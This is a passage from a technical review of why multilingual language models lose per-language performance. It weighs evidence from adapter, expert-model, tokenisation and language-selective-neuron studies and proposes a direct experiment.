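| Shared adapters | 84.8 | 57.8 | 59.1 | 41.0 |
| Private adapters | 85.0 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Private adapters, new training method | 86.1 | 61.5 | 61.4 | 42.4 |

Giving each language its own feed-forward blocks recovered most of the loss within each language but almost eliminated transfer from English. Some of the sharing that contributes to the loss evidently also supports transfer.

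The last two rows are the best evidence that training itself causes part of the loss, because the two models have the same number of parameters. The new method updates each language's adapters to make the next update to the shared weights better for both languages, instead of only for the language in the current batch. Ordinary private adapters closed 14% of the gap with monolingual models on finding names and 29% on answering questions, while the new method closed 64% and 82%. So better weights existed for a model of this size than the ones ordinary training produced.

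Wang and colleagues also looked for language-specific parameters by pruning. They froze a bilingual model's weights and, for each language separately, learned which groups of parameters they could remove with little harm. The parameters kept for English and Arabic overlapped more in the lower layers than in the upper ones, and more in attention than in the feed-forward blocks. Studies of neurons have similarly found most language-selective neurons in late feed-forward layers. Many of the parameters that mattered least for Arabic were needed for English. This suggests that some parameters served mainly English, but not that the model would have done better in Arabic with more Arabic-specific parameters.

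*Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026) concludes from experiments with small models that multilingual data do not necessarily cause interference between languages. The paper cautions that models this small score close to chance on many tasks, which could hide interference.

### Words in pieces

*Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (Trott and Rivière, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on vocabulary. It tests whether models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". People had rated how related the word's two meanings were in 672 pairs of English sentences and 812 pairs of Spanish ones. For each layer of a model, Trott and Rivière calculated how much of the variation in these ratings was explained by the distance between the word's two vectors. They compared ten English, ten Spanish and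 four multilingual encoders.

For models of equal size, the share of variation explained was 0.16 lower in multilingual models. Trott and Rivière considered three possible reasons:

- The vectors might point in a narrower range of directions, which makes meanings harder to tell apart. This was the case in both languages.
- The models might pay less attention to the word that settles the meaning, such as "marinated". This was the case only in Spanish.
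- The vocabulary might split more words into pieces. In multilingual models, the ambiguous words had an average of 0.23 more tokens.

Together, these three factors predicted performance well enough that also knowing whether a model was multilingual did not improve the prediction. But more attention to the key word, one of the three factors, went with worse performance, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The lower attention in multilingual models therefore cannot explain why they did worse.

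Splitting words into more tokens seems to matter most. In the combined analysis, each extra token in the ambiguous word was associated with a 0.58 drop in the share of variation explained. If this figure applies to the average difference of 0.23 tokens, splitting accounts for about 0.13 of the 0.16 loss. By the same method, the narrower range of directions accounts for only about 0.02.

This is a rough calculation from a correlational study with only four multilingual models. Trott and Rivière point out that some unmeasured difference between the models could be responsible, or that the splitting could itself cause the other two effects. They suggest changing each factor directly to see whether performance improves. Conneau and colleagues did something like this when they enlarged the vocabulary without adding parameters, and accuracy rose. The vocabulary is therefore probably a cause of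 the loss in many models, though not in experiments that keep the tokeniser constant.

### Giving languages their own parameters

If languages compete for parameters, giving each language some of its own should help. Pfeiffer and colleagues built X-MOD on this principle. After each feed-forward block, it has a small module for every language, and text passes only through the module for its own language. The comparison model has one module per layer that all languages share, so both models do the same amount of computation. When each of the original languages kept the same number of examples, the comparison model got worse as more languages were added, while X-MOD's perplexity stayed about the same or improved.

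However, X-MOD grows with each added language. It has 270 million shared parameters and a private module of 7 million for each language, so with 75 languages it has 795 million, compared with 277 million for the fully shared model. Its success could come from the larger total or from giving each language its own parameters. The private modules also keep some of the languages' gradients apart, so they would help even if conflicting gradients were the only cause of the loss. A fairer test of the capacity account would compare X-MOD with a fully shared model of 795 million parameters, although that model would need more computation for each token.

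The result counts against the idea that languages simply divide a model among themselves. If they did, going from 13 to 75 languages would have cut each language's share of X-MOD from about 28 million parameters to 11 million (an equal share of the common part plus the language's own module), and performance should have fallen. But private modules, each containing 2.5% of the parameters used for its language, were enough to prevent the loss.

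Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models*, separated languages more completely. They made several copies of the 1.7-billion-parameter XGLM model and trained each one further on different languages. They used 10.5 billion tokens in total, across 16 languages, regardless of the number of copies. Average perplexity was 12.19 with eight copies, each trained on two languages, and 12.97 with a single copy trained on all 16.

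The eight copies have 13.6 billion parameters in total, although only one copy processes each text. Each copy also received an equal share of the training, so languages with less text may have got more training than in the single model. Both differences could have contributed to the improvement.

More surprisingly, 16 copies with one language each did worse than eight copies with two each. Perplexity was higher in every language except Swahili, and in some languages it was even higher than the single model's. If competition were the main problem, a language should do best with 1.7 billion parameters to itself. With this amount of training, learning alongside a similar language apparently helped more than sharing capacity with it hurt. Swahili may be the exception because its partner was Vietnamese, which is not closely related.

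In *NeuronMoE*, Li and Yanaka (2026) used language-selective neurons to decide where to add parameters. They extended Llama 3.2 3B to Greek by adding experts (alternative feed-forward blocks). They used the method of Kojima and colleagues to find up to 1,000 neurons each for English and Greek, then gave each layer between one and six experts, depending on how many of these neurons it contained. The first layer had 342 and received six experts, while most middle layers had fewer than 20 and received one.

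This took 49 experts, compared with 84 for an earlier method based on how similar the languages' representations are in each layer. Li and Yanaka describe the performance as comparable, but the final Greek scores were 0.4 to 2.8 points lower across all four tests, while English scores were slightly higher. The main comparison changes both the number of experts and their position, so it does not show that neuron counts are a good guide to where a model needs capacity. Comparing 49 experts placed by neuron counts with 49 spread evenly would test this. The experiments also added only one language at a time, so they provide little evidence about competition among many.

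### Can neuron counts measure capacity?

Counting language-selective neurons seems to measure how much of a model's capacity each language uses. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, Tang and colleagues assigned about 5,500 neurons to each language other than English. At that rate, 100 languages would need 550,000 neurons, or 24% of the model's 2.29 million, and about 415 languages would use all of them.

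This calculation fails because LAPE selects a fixed total number of neurons. With 100 languages, it would still select about 23,000, or 230 per language if no neuron is selected for more than one language. So neither 230 nor 5,500 measures how many neurons a language needs.

Adding up the lists also counts shared neurons more than once. Related languages share more of them, as Gurgurov and colleagues also found. A model that already handles Spanish would therefore probably need fewer new neurons for Portuguese than for Thai, so the number needed is not the same for every language.

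There is another reason why the lengths of the lists are a poor guide to capacity. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* reports very high proportions of LAPE neurons for Quechua, Swahili and Tamil in some models, and the lowest for English in all of them. If longer lists meant more capacity, these models would be using more for languages with little training text than for English. The paper suggests that such languages may need more dedicated neurons because they are complex or rare in training. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* suggests that Dutch and Italian need fewer in the early layers because their representations are already close to English. But if selective neurons develop because languages use different tokens, as Armstrong and colleagues propose, they could also appear in a model with plenty of unused capacity.

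Languages can also interfere with each other inside the same neurons. Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, trained separate copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to translate between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu. In the middle and upper layers, the copies used almost the same neurons at almost the same rates, with a cosine similarity typically above 0.98. Yet models made by combining the copies' weights could barely translate from English. Their average BLEU score was at most 3.6, compared with 18.2 for the separate copies. In the last layer, the copies' internal vectors had become incompatible, which can't be detected by counting neurons.

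The same study shows that the number of parameters and the number of languages do not by themselves determine the loss. When Gain and colleagues trained one model to translate from English into German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian, its average BLEU score was 24.8, the same as for four separate models. One model for the four Indian languages scored 11.2, compared with 18.2 for separate models. The number of parameters was the same in both cases, but the original model was much worse at translating into the Indian languages, so it had more to learn.

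Researchers do not yet seem to have tracked how the number of selective neurons changes as they add languages to a model's training. The closest study may be *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025), which followed neurons through successive stages of BLOOM's training and describes a shift from language-specific to shared ones, but BLOOM's set of languages stayed the same. Harrasse and colleagues varied the share of English in their four main models, but not the set of languages.

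A direct test would train models of one size on, say, 5, 10, 20 and 50 languages, keeping the text and tokeniser the same for the first five. It would then count the selective neurons for those five, using a fixed threshold instead of a quota and comparing the same languages each time. If languages compete for neurons, each of the five should have fewer selective neurons as others join, and the languages that lose the most selective neurons should have the largest rise in loss. If the loss rises while the counts stay the same, competition for selective neurons is probably not the cause. Repeating the test with a larger model, and separately with a training method that reduces gradient conflict, would show whether extra parameters or better training does more to prevent the rise in loss.
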